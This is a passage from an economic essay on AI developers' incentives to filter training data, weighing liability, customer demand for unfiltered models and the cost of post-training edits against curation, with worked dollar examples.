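Ordinary requests from individuals seem to put less pressure on developers. Anthropic has a process for people to exercise their rights over personal data in its training material. But according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, these rights are limited, acting on requests can be complex, and the company may decline them where it has a lawful reason. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, interprets this to mean that people can't fully enforce deletion once their data have shaped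 the weights, though its interpretation isn't a legal ruling.

Liability would change the incentives more directly than disclosure, because it makes the developer pay more of the loss. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) compared liability with patching in a model of a software monopolist. How well liability worked depended on how losses varied. Patches could improve security and benefit society whatever the pattern of losses, as long as they were cheap for customers to install or for the company to develop.

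That result favours patches, but it concerns risks to customers. A customer who loses data can install a patch or buy another product, but a stranger harmed by someone else's use of an AI model can do neither. Without liability, the developer may bear little of the stranger's loss beyond the damage to its reputation. For harms like these, curation is most likely to fall short of what would be best for society.

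### Customers who want the unfiltered model

Customers often push developers to curate less, as Stability AI's users did before it loosened its filter. People notice when a model can't do something they want, but not when a filter has prevented harm.

Knowledge that worries safety researchers can also be valuable to a language model's paying customers. Anthropic's separate programme for biomedical organisations suggests there is demand for it. Suppose the company in the invented example expects to earn $5 million from biologists who would leave if it filtered the training data heavily. Losing that revenue would outweigh the $1.5 million that curation is worth, so the company would choose later safeguards even if filtering took no computing power.

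Such a decision isn't necessarily bad for society, because biologists may use the knowledge to develop vaccines. The simple economic model includes such benefits only as far as customers pay for them, so it can understate society's losses from curation as well as from a failure. Offering approved users a version of the AI model that retains this knowledge could save much of the revenue.

### How cheap edits can improve curation

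Cheap edits could also lead to better curation, because they let a developer wait to see which problems occur. Suppose a company foresees ten possible harms, each with a 10% chance of appearing, and filtering the training data for each costs $100,000. Filtering for all ten before training would cost $1 million, though on average only one would appear. The company could instead edit the model for $10,000 when a harm appears, then pay $100,000 to filter that subject from its next model's training data.

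Waiting saves $890,000 on average. If edits fail 40% of the time and filters fail 10% of the time, waiting also adds 0.3L to the expected loss, where L is the cost of a failure. Waiting is therefore cheaper if a failure costs less than about $3 million. Waiting would suit many embarrassing faults in a closed chatbot, but not a harm like a biological attack, where one failure could cost far more than all ten filters.

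Edits can also let a developer deal with an unforeseen harm without retraining the model. Spending several million dollars on retraining to remove one minor fault could leave less money for examining the next dataset properly.

Material prepared for editing a model can also help build filters. O'Brien and colleagues built and tested their filters with papers and an exam that Li and colleagues had prepared for unlearning. A developer that has defined a harm and found examples of it for an edit can likewise reuse the definition and examples when it curates its next dataset.

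This benefit depends on the developer adding the filter to its next training run. A company racing its rivals may prefer to repeat an edit that seemed to work, especially if only attackers would notice the difference. It could guard against this by recording every edit and requiring a decision about the corresponding training data before the next run. Publishing those decisions, with the amount of data removed, would also let researchers check whether edits are replacing curation.
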